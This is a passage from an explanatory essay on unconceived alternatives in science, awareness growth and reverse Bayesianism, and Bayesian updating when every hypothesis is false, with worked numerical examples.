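2. Eliminative inference is reliable only if the theories under consideration include all the plausible ones.
3. In virtually every field, past scientists repeatedly failed to think of very different theories that the evidence of the time supported equally well.
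4. Scientists today are probably failing in the same way.

Stanford concludes that people should not believe these theories' claims about the fundamental workings of nature, but should use the theories as instruments and trust only their consequences for things people can observe or establish independently. In mechanics, one of Stanford's examples, Aristotle's theory gave way to Descartes's, then to Newton's and then to modern physics. The evidence available while each earlier theory was dominant also supported the later ones, which nobody had yet thought of.

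In Stanford (2006), *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, the threat comes from alternatives that the evidence of the day supported well and that scientists later adopted, rather than from far-fetched possibilities.

The argument is about elimination because ruling out a rival helps the remaining theories only in proportion to the probability they already have, and the catch-all takes its share. Samuel Ruhmkorff gives a formula for this in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*. If no evidence counts against the catch-all, the highest probability that elimination can give the best theory is

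P(best theory) / [P(best theory) + P(catch-all)]

This gives the 50% limit from the earlier example, in which the best theory and the catch-all started out equally probable. If the catch-all starts with a quarter of the best theory's probability, the limit is 80%. Discovering one of the missing theories does not necessarily raise the limit, because the discovery is also a sign that there may be more. Ruhmkorff suggests the discovery might even be a reason to increase the catch-all's probability.

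Stanford's argument differs from an older one, which holds that every theory has rivals that make exactly the same predictions. In Newton's physics, for example, no observation can reveal whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant speed in one direction. But these rivals merely add a claim about absolute motion that a sensible physicist could leave out. Some philosophers have tried to produce a rival for any theory by supposing that powerful beings arrange our experiences to make the theory look true. Stanford thinks this only revives Descartes's evil demon, which casts doubt on every belief equally.

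Unconceived alternatives usually make different predictions from existing theories, so a future experiment could decide between them. Stanford therefore calls the problem transient, but also recurrent, because there tends to be another unconceived alternative each time. According to Lipton, a scientist who knew every possible theory would have no unconceived alternatives, but might still be unable to choose between theories that the evidence supports equally.

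### What Darwin did not think of

Stanford's main historical case is heredity. In 1868, Charles Darwin proposed a theory called pangenesis, which Novick and Scholl describe in detail in *Presume It Not*. According to the theory, every cell in the body throws off tiny particles called gemmules, which circulate and multiply by dividing. The gemmules collect in the reproductive cells and pass to the offspring, where they direct the growth of the body.

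The theory explained a lot. It held that children resemble their parents because they receive their parents' gemmules. Darwin believed that children could inherit changes acquired during a parent's life, and circulating gemmules would carry those changes. Gemmules gathering at a wound would explain how some animals regrow a limb. If gemmules could also lie dormant for generations, a child might show a trait last seen in a distant ancestor.

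In pangenesis, Darwin's theory of heredity, the parent's body causes the features of the child's body. Darwin did not consider that both might have a common cause. In modern genetics, for example, a parent and child can both have red hair because each developed from the same hereditary material, and the parent's hair contributes nothing. Darwin failed to see that a common-cause theory could explain heredity equally well, even after Francis Galton presented one. Publicly, he called pangenesis provisional, but in a letter to the botanist Joseph Hooker he felt sure that if the theory died it would "at some future time reappear".

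August Weismann's theory later replaced Galton's, and genetics replaced Weismann's. According to Stanford, each of the three men could not conceive of the theory that replaced his own.

Novick and Scholl accept that Darwin missed a serious alternative, but object that other biologists did not share his confidence. The critic George Henry Lewes granted that pangenesis brought together more facts than any earlier attempt, but complained that "all its elements are inferences". The botanist Federico Delpino objected that no one knew whether gemmules existed, what attracted them to the reproductive cells, what made them develop, or whether they could multiply. Both men wanted evidence for gemmules that was independent of how much they would explain.

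Novick and Scholl think biologists have long required theories to have independent evidence that the proposed cause exists and that it can produce the effect. They argue that genetics met this standard step by step. Breeding experiments established that hereditary differences came from differences in the reproductive cells, later work located those differences on chromosomes, and biochemists then showed that nucleic acids transmit heritable traits.

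This is a good objection to the first step of Stanford's argument, at least in biology, since a theory with independent evidence for its causes does not rest on elimination alone. It also suggests that people can avoid false confidence without thinking of the right answer, since neither Lewes nor Delpino needed a better theory of heredity to make his criticism. But the standard can fail, because biologists can also fail to think of another explanation for the result of a breeding experiment. Novick and Scholl acknowledge that scepticism about pangenesis does not by itself show that modern theories are true.

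### Whether scientists now search more thoroughly

The inference from past scientists to present ones assumes that scientists today are about as likely to miss an alternative as their predecessors were. Dellsén argues in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals* that, for many current theories, they are less likely to. The argument starts from the observation that failing to find something is better evidence of its absence if the search would probably have found it had it existed.

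Suppose there are 100 successful theories, and 80 of them have an equally well-supported rival. If scientists find rivals to 90% of those 80, they miss 8. Then 28 theories have no known rival, and 20 of those (71%) actually have none. If scientists find rivals to only half of the 80, they miss 40, and only 20 of the 60 theories without a known rival (33%) actually have none. A thorough search can therefore justify some confidence that a theory without a known rival has none, even when most theories have rivals.

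Dellsén names four things that affect how thorough scientists are, without trying to measure thoroughness itself. They are how hard the subject is to think about, how open scientists are to new ideas, how many well-trained people work on the problem, and how long they have had. In the study of heredity, the last two have changed greatly. The theories of Darwin, Galton and Weismann came and went within about three decades, while scientists have accepted Mendelian genetics for more than a century. In Darwin's day, many branches of biology had only one specialist at a time.

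The comparison is similar for light. Augustin-Jean Fresnel's theory that light is a wave in a material medium dates from 1818, and James Clerk Maxwell proposed a rival in 1855. The photon theory dates from 1905, and a far larger community of physicists has worked with it for over a century.

Newton's mechanics is an awkward case for Dellsén, because a fairly large community accepted it for a long time before Einstein replaced it. Dellsén replies that such cases are rare and that a thorough search was never supposed to be infallible.

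The number of people matters less if they all search in the same way. Suppose each of 100 scientists has a 2% chance of thinking of a particular theory. If their chances are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one will think of it. If they share training and blind spots, that chance could be close to 2%. Dellsén's argument does weaken the inference from Darwin's day to the present, but how much depends on how different the additional scientists are from one another.

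### Which theories the argument applies to

Ruhmkorff accepts much of Stanford's reasoning but thinks it undermines its own conclusion. Stanford does not want to doubt everything, so he applies the argument only in fields where people have probably not considered all the plausible theories. He therefore needs a way to identify those fields.

One possible sign that a field is vulnerable to unconceived alternatives is that its range of possible theories looks open-ended. But in Stanford's historical cases, scientists thought they had covered the possibilities and were wrong. Ruhmkorff argues that if people judge this badly, they cannot use the same judgement to decide which fields are safe. Even a list that covers every case can be misleading. For example, one exhaustive list says that humans evolved only in Africa, only elsewhere, in both or in neither. But as genetic evidence accumulated,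 researchers began comparing theories about how much early humans interbred with different archaic populations, which those four options do not distinguish.

The other possible sign is a field's own history, but it is unclear how to generalize from it. Nineteenth-century biologists missed good theories of heredity. Their failure might be a reason to doubt modern genetics, which has the same subject, or it might not be, because modern genetics is so different. It is even less clear what their failure implies about chemistry.

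Ruhmkorff also argues that the historical record shows at most that people are bad at noticing alternatives that exist, not that alternatives to today's theories exist. Suppose scientists notice a rival for only half of the theories that have one. If 80 of the 100 theories have rivals, 60 theories have no known rival, and only 20 of those (33%) really have none. If just 8 have rivals, the figure is 92 out of 96 (96%). A historian who studies only theories that later lost to a rival can learn how often people missed one, but not how many theories never had one.

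This objection weakens Stanford's general conclusion more than the warning behind it. Someone who doesn't know which fields have missing theories isn't entitled to assume that a particular field has none. Ruhmkorff thinks evidence that a field has no missing theories may come eventually, for instance if its theories stay stable for a long time while people try hard to replace them, but this may take generations. Until then, Ruhmkorff tentatively allows scientists to be more or less optimistic, partly because some may work better if they believe their theories.

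### When finding no rival counts as evidence

Physicists sometimes trust a theory they cannot yet test, partly because nobody has found another that works. String theory is an example, since its distinctive effects are far beyond the reach of current experiments. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) prove that failing to find an alternative can raise a theory's probability, if certain assumptions hold.

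The failure tells people something about how many alternatives there are, and the number of alternatives affects how likely it is that they have found the right theory. Let Y be the number of alternatives that satisfy the same theoretical constraints, fit the existing data and make different predictions about future experiments. Let F be the fact that scientists have looked hard and found none, and let D be the difficulty of the problem. T is the claim that the theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations. The proof has five assumptions:

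- For someone who already knew Y, learning F would not change the probability of T.
- D is independent of Y.
- Having more alternatives never makes F more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
- Having more alternatives never makes T more likely.
- At least two values of Y have nonzero probability and differ in their effects, with the smaller one making both F and T more likely.

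Let yᵢ be the probability that there are i alternatives and dⱼ the probability that the difficulty is j. Let tᵢ be the probability of T given i alternatives, and fᵢⱼ the probability of F given i alternatives and difficulty j. Dawid and colleagues show that

P(T and F) − P(T)P(F) = ½ Σ dⱼ yᵢ yₖ (tᵢ − tₖ)(fᵢⱼ − fₖⱼ)

The sum runs over every difficulty j and every pair of different numbers i and k. Neither bracket can be negative when i is smaller than k, and neither can be positive when i is larger, so their product is never negative. The last assumption makes at least one term greater than zero. The left side is therefore positive, so T is more probable given F than without it.

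For example, suppose a theory is equally likely to have one alternative or nine. It has a 50% chance of being adequate if there is one and a 10% chance if there are nine, so its overall chance is 30%. Suppose also that scientists searching for alternatives have a 60% chance of failing to find any if there is one, and a 10% chance if there are nine. Failing to find any then raises the theory's chance of being adequate from 30% to 44%.

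The increase is smaller if the problem may be too hard. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it is so hard that scientists would find no alternative 95% of the time, whether there is one or there are nine. Finding none then raises the theory's probability only from 30% to 34%, but raises the probability that the problem is too hard from 50% to 73%. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that the failure to find alternatives may support the explanation that the problem is too hard more than it supports the theory.

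Critics have questioned several of the assumptions. A sceptic who is certain that there are infinitely many alternatives will reject the last one, and no failed search will change their mind. Dawid and colleagues regard such certainty as dogmatic, and extend the proof to anyone who thinks the number might be infinite but is not sure. They also count theories that make the same predictions as one theory, because otherwise it would be easy to invent infinitely many, so their conclusion is about empirical adequacy and not truth. Van Basshuysen, in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] No Alternatives Argument* objects that the proof begs the question for an empiricist, because it can persuade only people who already accept its conclusion.

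The argument also assumes that a problem's difficulty is independent of the number of alternatives, which is doubtful because a complicated problem might allow more solutions. But Frederik Herzberg proves a more general version without that assumption in *A note on “The no alternatives argument”* (2014).

Tushar Menon raised a different objection, that the increase is large only for someone who starts with implausible beliefs about how many alternatives there are. In *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, Dawid (2021) replies that these beliefs are plausible in a successful research field. Dawid and colleagues had already suggested why. If similar theories in a field have often made correct predictions, they probably had few alternatives, because scientists would otherwise have been unlikely to pick the right one so often.

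The theorem is compatible with Stanford's history. Darwin could find no better theory of heredity, and under the five assumptions this gave pangenesis some support. But if people usually overlook alternatives whether there are few or many, finding none is only weak evidence for a theory.

### Applying the argument to other reasoners

Stanford's argument applies to any reasoner, human or not, that has a record of past failures and a reason to expect more of them. Suppose a language model listed possible causes for 200 faults that engineers had already diagnosed, and left out the real cause 60 times. Its next list would have about a 30% chance of leaving out the real cause. This estimate avoids the problem with Stanford's historical cases because the record includes the model's successes as well as its failures.

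The past failures that the argument cites must be failures to consider the true answer. A model that lists the real cause but ranks it last has misjudged it, and better evidence might correct the ranking. Darwin's mistake was to leave the common-cause theory out of the comparison, and a record of bad rankings would be a poor guide to how often such omissions happen.

There must also be reason to think that the search has not changed. Stanford can argue that today's scientists have the same kind of minds as Darwin's contemporaries, and Dellsén can reply that today's scientists are far more numerous and have had longer to look. A new version, a different prompt or an unfamiliar subject might make a language model's old record misleading in either direction. In the invented-language experiment, a record from one version of the setup would have been a poor guide to the others.

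## Revising probabilities when a new hypothesis appears

Sometimes a person thinks of the missing explanation later. A doctor with a feverish patient, for example, might remember tick-borne infections on the drive home. The new hypothesis then needs a probability, and the probabilities of the old hypotheses may need to change to make room for it. Philosophers use the term "awareness growth" for coming to consider a new possibility, as distinct from learning that something is true. They disagree about which of the old probabilities, if any, should stay the same.

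### Why conditioning cannot add a hypothesis

Philosophers use the term conditioning for learning from evidence by Bayes' rule. After a person learns evidence E, the new probability of each hypothesis is its old probability given E. Tick-borne infection is a new hypothesis with no old probability, so conditioning can't give it a new one.

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson break conditioning on evidence E into two principles: the person becomes certain of E, and every probability conditional on E stays the same. Together, these principles determine all the new probabilities. But when a doctor first thinks of tick-borne infection as a possible diagnosis, there is no E to condition on. The doctor has added a hypothesis to the list without learning that it, or any hypothesis already there, is true.

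Mahtani (2020) points out in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* that adding the infection as a hypothesis with a probability of zero would not help, because conditioning can't raise that probability.

### Splitting a possibility and adding one

When a doctor divides "viral infection" into measles and other viruses, the list of possible causes becomes more detailed but covers the same possibilities. Philosophers call this refinement. Adding tick-borne infection is an expansion, because the new cause is incompatible with both of the old ones and the old list was not exhaustive.

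The philosopher Richard Bradley argues that probabilities should change as little as possible, whether a new hypothesis subdivides an old one or adds an alternative to the existing ones. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that tomorrow will be cold and cloudy, then realizes that the air could also be humid or dry. Bradley holds that "cold and cloudy" should stay at 20%, divided between the humid and dry versions. If the person instead realizes that it might be misty, which rules out cloud, rain, snow and sun, the old probabilities have to shrink to make room for mist, and Bradley thinks they should all shrink in the same proportion.

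### Keeping the old ratios

Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, gave this idea its name and an economic foundation. If P is a person's probabilities before awareness grows and P⁺ is the probabilities afterwards, then for any two incompatible old hypotheses A and B,

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

When a new possibility is added, reverse Bayesianism scales down the probabilities of the others in proportion, so the ratios between them stay the same. This is the reverse of conditioning, which removes possibilities and scales up the rest in proportion. Wenmackers and Romeijn's open-minded Bayesianism also requires the ratios between the old possibilities to stay the same.

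Suppose hypothesis A has a probability of 0.6, B has 0.3 and the catch-all has 0.1. Someone then thinks of a new hypothesis, C. The table shows two ways to adjust the probabilities to include it.

| | A | B | C | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.30 | | 0.10 |
| C takes 0.04 from the catch-all | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| C takes 30% of every probability | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.07 |

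A is twice as probable as B in every row, so reverse Bayesianism allows both changes. It doesn't determine whether C should get 4% or 30%, so the person has to judge that from C's merits.

Once the new hypothesis C has a probability, conditioning on observations can raise it, which was impossible while C was missing from the list. Suppose C starts at 0.04, and the next observation has a likelihood of 0.5 under C and 0.01 under every other hypothesis. Multiplying each probability by its likelihood gives 0.02 for C and a total of 0.0096 for the others, so C rises from 4% to 68%.

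People seem to follow reverse Bayesianism in some conditions. In *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events*, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2025) ran experiments in which participants faced events they had not foreseen. When the changed situation still contained elements of the old one, the researchers found no systematic departure from the rule. When a complete change of regime was possible, participants eventually dropped their old model for a very different one. These results don't establish whether people should revise their beliefs in these ways.

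### When a new possibility favours an old hypothesis

Steele and Stefánsson give an everyday case in which a new hypothesis ought to change the ratio between the probabilities of two old ones. You see your partner enter your best friend's house after claiming to be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday. You had not thought of that, and an affair now seems much less likely relative to an ordinary warm friendship.

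Suppose, for example, that you started with a 10% probability of an affair and 90% of a friendship. You put the chance of such a sighting on a given evening at 9% if they were having an affair, but only 0.1% if they were just friends, because you could think of hardly any innocent reason for the lie. Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of the sighting gives 0.009 for an affair and 0.0009 for friendship, so an affair is ten times as probable. But friends also plan parties, and if that raises the chance of the sighting under friendship to 1%, the product for friendship becomes 0.009 and the two hypotheses are equally probable. Reverse Bayesianism would keep the odds at ten to one, although they were that high only because you had overlooked the possibility of a party.

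One could object that you have simply discovered a mistake in your earlier reasoning. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson accept this, but reply that you discovered the mistake by becoming more aware. They also see no reason to preserve the ratios in a set of beliefs you now know to be flawed.

Another defence divides the event into two steps. First you become aware of the party and keep the old ratios, and then you learn something that changes them. *Extended Bayesianism*, a model in *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019), takes this approach by adding an ordinary conditioning step to reverse Bayesianism. Steele and Stefánsson find the second step hard to justify in the party case, because nothing seems to happen after the first step that you could learn from.

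Merely learning that a possibility exists can also be informative. *Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) gives the example of a mathematician who hears of the Riemann hypothesis for the first time, without learning whether it is true. The mathematician may still change their methods of proof and their beliefs about what is true.

Defenders of reverse Bayesianism could adopt a weaker rule, which Steele and Stefánsson call Awareness Rigidity. It preserves the old probabilities only conditional on the truth lying among the old possibilities. Suppose a nineteenth-century physicist is 90% sure that the measured speed of light depends on the observer's motion, and then gives a 50% probability to special relativity, under which it does not. Conditional on Newton's theory, the probability that the speed depends on motion is still 90%, but the overall probability falls to 45%. Awareness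 Rigidity allows this drop, which reverse Bayesianism forbids.

But the weaker rule fails when someone splits old possibilities without adding any. In another of Steele and Stefánsson's examples, you think a foreign film at the local cinema is equally likely to be a thriller or a comedy. Then you realize its language could be simple or difficult. You know the owner has simple tastes, and you associate simple language with thrillers. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that the language is simple, and that thrillers make up 70% of films with simple language and 30% of the others. The probability of a thriller then rises from 50% to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62%. You haven't ruled out any old possibility, but noticing the language connected your beliefs about the owner's tastes and about thrillers.

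### Two cases with the same starting numbers

Mahtani's examples suggest that no formula could decide which ratios to keep. In one, you are staying in a flat that your friend Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. You hear singing in the shower and give each of them a 0.5 probability of being the singer. "A tenant is singing" also gets 0.5, because Bob is the only tenant you have thought of. Then you realize there might be another tenant.

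The other example is a fair coin. Heads and tails each have a probability of 0.5, and you think the tails side always shows a lion, so "lion" also has a probability of 0.5. Then you find out that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side instead.

The table gives the new possibility 0.2 in both cases, to make them easy to compare.

| Case | Before | After | Ratio that stays the same |
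|---|---|---|---|
| Singer | Landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | Landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, other tenant 0.2 | Landlord to Bob |
| Coin | Heads 0.5, lion 0.5 | Heads 0.5, lion 0.3, Stonehenge 0.2 | Heads to tails |

Learning of a second tenant adds a person who might be singing, so the probability that a tenant is singing should rise to 0.6. Learning that the tails side of a coin might have a second design does not make tails more likely. If reverse Bayesianism applied to every pair of old claims, "Bob is singing" would have to stay as probable as "a tenant is singing", and "the coin lands showing the lion" as probable as "the coin lands tails". There would then be zero probability that the other tenant is singing or that the coin lands showing Stonehenge.

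Steele and Stefánsson suggested keeping the ratio between two probabilities only when the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison. Mahtani shows that their early version of this restriction works for the singer but not for the coin. In the coin case, it keeps heads and the lion equal, at 40% each, which makes tails 60% likely. The two cases have the same logical structure and starting numbers, so the difference must come from something else.

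Mahtani thinks the probability you give a new hypothesis comes from attitudes you already had toward possibilities you were not consciously considering. Suppose you are staying in your friends' flat and learn that another tenant lives there. This would hardly surprise you on a first visit to what looks like communal housing, but you would be astonished if you had often stayed there and your friends told you everything. Something about your state of mind explains the difference, even though you had not thought of another tenant in either case. On this view, some of what looks like awareness growth is just a belief you already had coming to mind. Mahtani sets aside radically new concepts, which are the hardest cases for scientists.

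In response, Steele and Stefánsson revise their restriction in *Beyond Uncertainty* so that the ratio of A's probability to B's stays fixed if the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison and Awareness Rigidity holds for both A and B. They acknowledge that this follows from the definitions, so it describes when reverse Bayesianism holds but gives no independent reason to follow it. A person still has to judge whether the new possibility is relevant, and Steele and Stefánsson doubt that any general rule can replace that judgement.

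In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) tries to defend reverse Bayesianism by adding a step before old and new probabilities are compared. A person first has to decide which claims in the new list are the same as claims in the old one. For example, "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" were equivalent before but are not equivalent now. Once the claims are matched, a reformulated version of the rule can handle Mahtani's cases. Roussos recommends changing as little as possible when matching claims, but works this out only for a special case.

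### Treating every new hypothesis as a split

De Canson (2024) argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that ordinary Bayesianism can represent awareness growth without any of these repairs. Suppose someone who has never heard of short stories receives a wrapped book and thinks it might be a novel, a collection of poems, or "something else". On learning about short stories, the person divides "something else" into short stories and whatever remains. De Canson calls this the refinement view because it treats expansion as refinement of the catch-all. The change in which C takes 0.04 from the catch-all has this form.

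De Canson argues that the catch-all follows from standard probability theory and is not a device for anticipating future discoveries. The theory requires anyone who has a probability for a claim to have one for its negation. Someone who can entertain "the book is a novel or a collection of poems" can therefore entertain "the book is neither", and if a book could be something else, that negation is the catch-all.

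De Canson also denies that a catch-all is always harder to assess than a named hypothesis. If the giver loves experimental literature, the recipient may have good reason to expect something other than a novel or poems, but no idea whether a novel is likelier than poems. This fairly answers the claim that nobody can say anything about a catch-all. It helps less with likelihoods, since the recipient cannot tell from knowing the giver how probable a later clue, such as the book's weight, would be under "something else".

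Steele and Stefánsson raise a different doubt, that defining "everything else" seems to require some grasp of all the possibilities, including those a person can't describe. They accept that people can use catch-all hypotheses, but not that rationality requires everyone to have one.

The refinement view also has trouble with someone who has left no probability for a catch-all. In the shower example, the landlord and Bob share all the probability, so there is no catch-all to split. De Canson replies that a person who thinks an incomplete list must be complete has misjudged what is possible, and that Bayesianism already has a well-known problem with people who make logical mistakes. That may be right, but a doctor who sincerely believed in a list of two causes still doesn't know what to do next. De Canson treats how probabilities should change as separate from how to represent the new possibility.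 The refinement view therefore leaves open how much of the catch-all a new hypothesis should take, and whether the old ratios should hold.

### What the arguments for conditioning imply

In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Pettigrew examines six arguments that all support conditioning when a person learns evidence but lead to different conclusions about what to do when awareness grows. The arguments come in three pairs, each with a practical version about the results of decisions and an epistemic version about goals such as accuracy.

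| Basis of the argument | When a possibility is split | When a possibility is added |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the plan for revising beliefs that has the best expected results | Anything Goes | Anything Goes |
| Avoid plans that are certain to do worse than an alternative | Weak Reflection Principle | Weak Reflection Principle |
| Choose the new probabilities that the old ones rate best | Conservatism | Anything Goes |

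Anything Goes places no constraint on how a person revises probabilities when a new hypothesis appears. To calculate the expected results of a plan, a person needs probabilities for the situations it covers. Nobody can do this for a plan that covers discovering a particular new idea, because considering the idea in order to assign it a probability already amounts to discovering it.

The Weak Reflection Principle requires your current probabilities to be a weighted average of the ones you might end up with. Suppose you think your friend Jan is equally likely to be on the political left or right. You plan to lower "left" to 5/12 if you learn to divide the left into socialists and communists, and to raise it to 7/12 if you learn to divide the right into social and fiscal conservatives. The plan seems pointless, but 5/12 and 7/12 average to 1/2, so the principle allows it.

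Pettigrew considers conservatism too strict because it requires every old probability to stay the same. Suppose you think Jan is equally likely to be a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, and then learn that there are two kinds of liberal. If you don't know how common any of these views is, you might reasonably give each of the four a quarter, which raises the probability of "liberal" from a third to a half. But the same reasoning applied to Mahtani's coin would give heads, the lion and Stonehenge a third each, making tails twice as likely as heads. Dividing probability equally makes sense only when you have no better information, and people know a lot about coins.

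When a new possibility is added, you can't use the old probabilities to rate the alternatives, because they no longer cover everything that might be true. Using them can also lead to bad bets. Suppose you give a probability of one third each to Jan being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. You should then be willing to buy three £1 bets, one on each view, that each pay £3 if Jan holds that view. Together, the bets can't make a profit, because you break even if Jan holds one of the three views and lose all £3 if Jan is a leftist, a possibility you had missed.

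Pettigrew concludes that the arguments apply to people only while they continue to accept their old probabilities as a guide. New evidence rarely undermines that acceptance, because people have usually considered the possibility of getting it. A new hypothesis is more likely to undermine it, since it may show that they would have started with different probabilities had they known of it. Usually this affects only the probabilities related to the new hypothesis. Learning that Jan might be a leftist, for example, gives people no reason to reconsider how many white rhinos are left. Pettigrew describes when people tend to give up their old probabilities but offers no rule for when they should.

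Someone who does give them up can set new priors over the longer list of hypotheses and condition on all the evidence again, much as the food inspector did after thinking of contaminated test strips. The doctor would then have to judge how plausible a tick-borne infection was before the rash appeared, while already knowing how well it would explain the rash.

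## What Bayesian updating does when every hypothesis is false

Until the doctor thinks of tick-borne infection, each new symptom or test result can only move probability between a drug reaction and a viral infection. Berk (1966) showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that, under certain conditions, nearly all the probability ends up on the hypotheses closest to the truth as evidence accumulates, even if none of them is close.

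### Berk's theorem

The theorem measures closeness by KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence), which is how badly one probability distribution predicts data drawn from another. If the data come from a distribution P and Q is a hypothesis about them, the divergence is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

The logarithm compares the probabilities that P and Q give to an outcome y, and the sum averages these comparisons over all possible outcomes, weighting each outcome by how often it really occurs. The divergence is zero only if P and Q are identical, and infinite if Q gives zero probability to something that can happen.

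In the notation of *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026), a paper on economic models of learning, the posterior concentrates on the set

Θ* = arg min D(P ‖ Q_θ)

which contains the hypotheses θ with the smallest divergence from P. If the hypothesis space includes the truth, the smallest divergence is zero and updating finds the truth. Otherwise the winner is only the least bad hypothesis.

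This happens because likelihoods multiply. Each observation multiplies the odds of hypothesis A against hypothesis B by the ratio of their likelihoods, and the average logarithm of that ratio is D(P ‖ B) − D(P ‖ A). After n observations, the odds are therefore roughly

prior odds × exp(n × [D(P ‖ B) − D(P ‖ A)])

Only the difference between the two divergences matters, just as only the ratio of the likelihoods mattered for the doctor.

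### A fair coin and two false hypotheses

Suppose a coin is fair, but someone considers only two hypotheses: that it lands heads 30% of the time, or 80% of the time. With natural logarithms, their divergences from the truth are:

- For 30%, 0.5 × log(0.5/0.3) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.7) ≈ 0.087
- For 80%, 0.5 × log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.223

The difference is about 0.136 per toss. The table shows what happens if the hypotheses start out equally probable and exactly half the tosses land heads.

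| Tosses | Odds for 30% over 80% | Probability of the 30% hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 20 | 15 to 1 | 94% |
| 50 | 900 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 800,000 to 1 | 99.9999% |

Confidence grows with the data whether or not the winning hypothesis is true. If the coin really landed heads 30% of the time, the odds would reach 800,000 to 1 after about 23 tosses, but the posterior does not show how many tosses that took. It also does not show how poorly the winning hypothesis fits the data, which requires a separate check. A coin with a 30% chance of heads would give 50 or more heads in 100 tosses only about once in 45,000 attempts.

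Confidence can also be high when no hypothesis is better than the others. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, consider a fair coin and two equally wrong hypotheses, that it lands heads 20% of the time or 80% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds for 80% by four, and each tail divides them by four. Starting from even odds, 55 heads in 100 tosses give odds of about a million to one for 80%, and 45 heads give the same odds for 20%. A fair coin produces a split at least that uneven about 37% of the time, and later tosses can shift the odds to favor the other hypothesis. Berk had already shown that when several hypotheses tie for closest to the truth, the posterior need not converge to a fixed distribution over them.

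An infinite hypothesis space can still omit the truth, just as the set of all straight lines omits the circle. Kleijn and van der Vaart proved in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) that the posterior still concentrates near the hypotheses closest to the truth when the space is infinite-dimensional.

### Closed, complete and open problems

Statisticians often classify these situations with a scheme José Bernardo and Adrian Smith set out in 1994, in which M stands for the list of candidate models. The definitions in the table follow *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017).

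| Setting | Where the true model is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| M-closed | On the list, though the reasoner doesn't know which one it is | A coin comes from a bag that holds only 30% coins and 80% coins |
| M-complete | Outside the list, but the reasoner uses the listed models because they are easier to compute or explain | An engineer has the full equations for airflow but compares three simpler formulas |
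| M-open | Outside the list, and the reasoner cannot write it down | A doctor is sure that no listed disease explains a rash but cannot say what does |

Authors distinguish M-complete from M-open problems differently. *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) calls a problem M-open only if nobody can conceptualize the process behind the data, while Yao and colleagues also include cases in which people merely lack the time or expertise to specify it.

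People can easily treat a problem as M-closed by mistake, as the doctor who weighed two causes and the person with the fair coin did.

*Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes a perceived logical tension in M-open problems. A prior normally gives the probability that each model is true, but someone who recognizes that a problem is M-open has already concluded that none of them is. One response, from the statisticians Merlise Clyde and Edwin Iversen, is to choose a model for its results, so the choice depends on what the model is for.

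### When the closest false hypothesis is good enough

Under Berk's theorem, updating settles on the hypothesis with the best average log score, which is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. That hypothesis may be good enough for some decisions and not for others. Suppose someone believes that a fair coin lands heads 30% of the time. If they guess tails every time, they will be right half the time, which is the best anyone can do. But they would also be willing to sell, for 40p, a bet that pays £1 on heads. They would expect to make 10p on each bet, but would lose 10p on average.

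With linear models, the closest hypothesis is useful for more purposes. These models predict a quantity y as a weighted sum of inputs plus random noise with variance σ². Grünwald and van Ommen give the relationship

average log loss = average squared error / (2σ²) + ½ log(2πσ²)

Log loss is the log score with its sign reversed, so lower is better. For any fixed σ², the model with the lowest log loss also has the lowest average squared error. If σ² can vary too, its best value equals the actual average squared error. An analyst who fits a straight line to a gentle curve can therefore get both the best available line and a correct estimate of its typical error. Both results assume that new data come from the same source as the old. If the curve bends sharply beyond the range of the data, the line could be badly wrong there.

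Good predictions also don't guarantee a good explanation. In Murphy (2026), *Model Discovery Agent*, a language model proposes formulas and a program fits them to experiments, including simulated chemical reactions. For one reaction, the formula predicted the rate with an error of 0.033, within the benchmark's limit of 0.05. But it multiplied the true law by extra factors for a second substrate, the reaction's product and the acidity, none of which affects the rate. A chemist could safely use the formula to predict similar reactions, but would be wrong to conclude from it that acidity matters.

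### A regression that fails to find the best model

Berk's result holds only under certain conditions. Grünwald and van Ommen show that standard updating can perform badly in an ordinary-looking regression. In their simplest example, the true relationship is a flat line, y = 0. A fair coin toss decides whether each data point lies exactly at (0, 0). If it doesn't, x is random between −1 and 1, and y is zero plus noise.

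The hypotheses are polynomial curves of degree 0 to 50, and all of them are false because they assume that the noise is equally strong everywhere. But the flat line, which is one of them, has the smallest KL divergence from the truth and gives the best predictions by squared error, so Bayesian updating should favor it.

With 100 data points, standard updating overfitted, and the average curve under the posterior bent to follow the noise. The main experiments used linear models with up to 50 inputs, only four of which mattered. At sample sizes up to 100, the average squared error was about three times that of the best model. Updating eventually recovered, but it needed much more data when there were up to 100 inputs.

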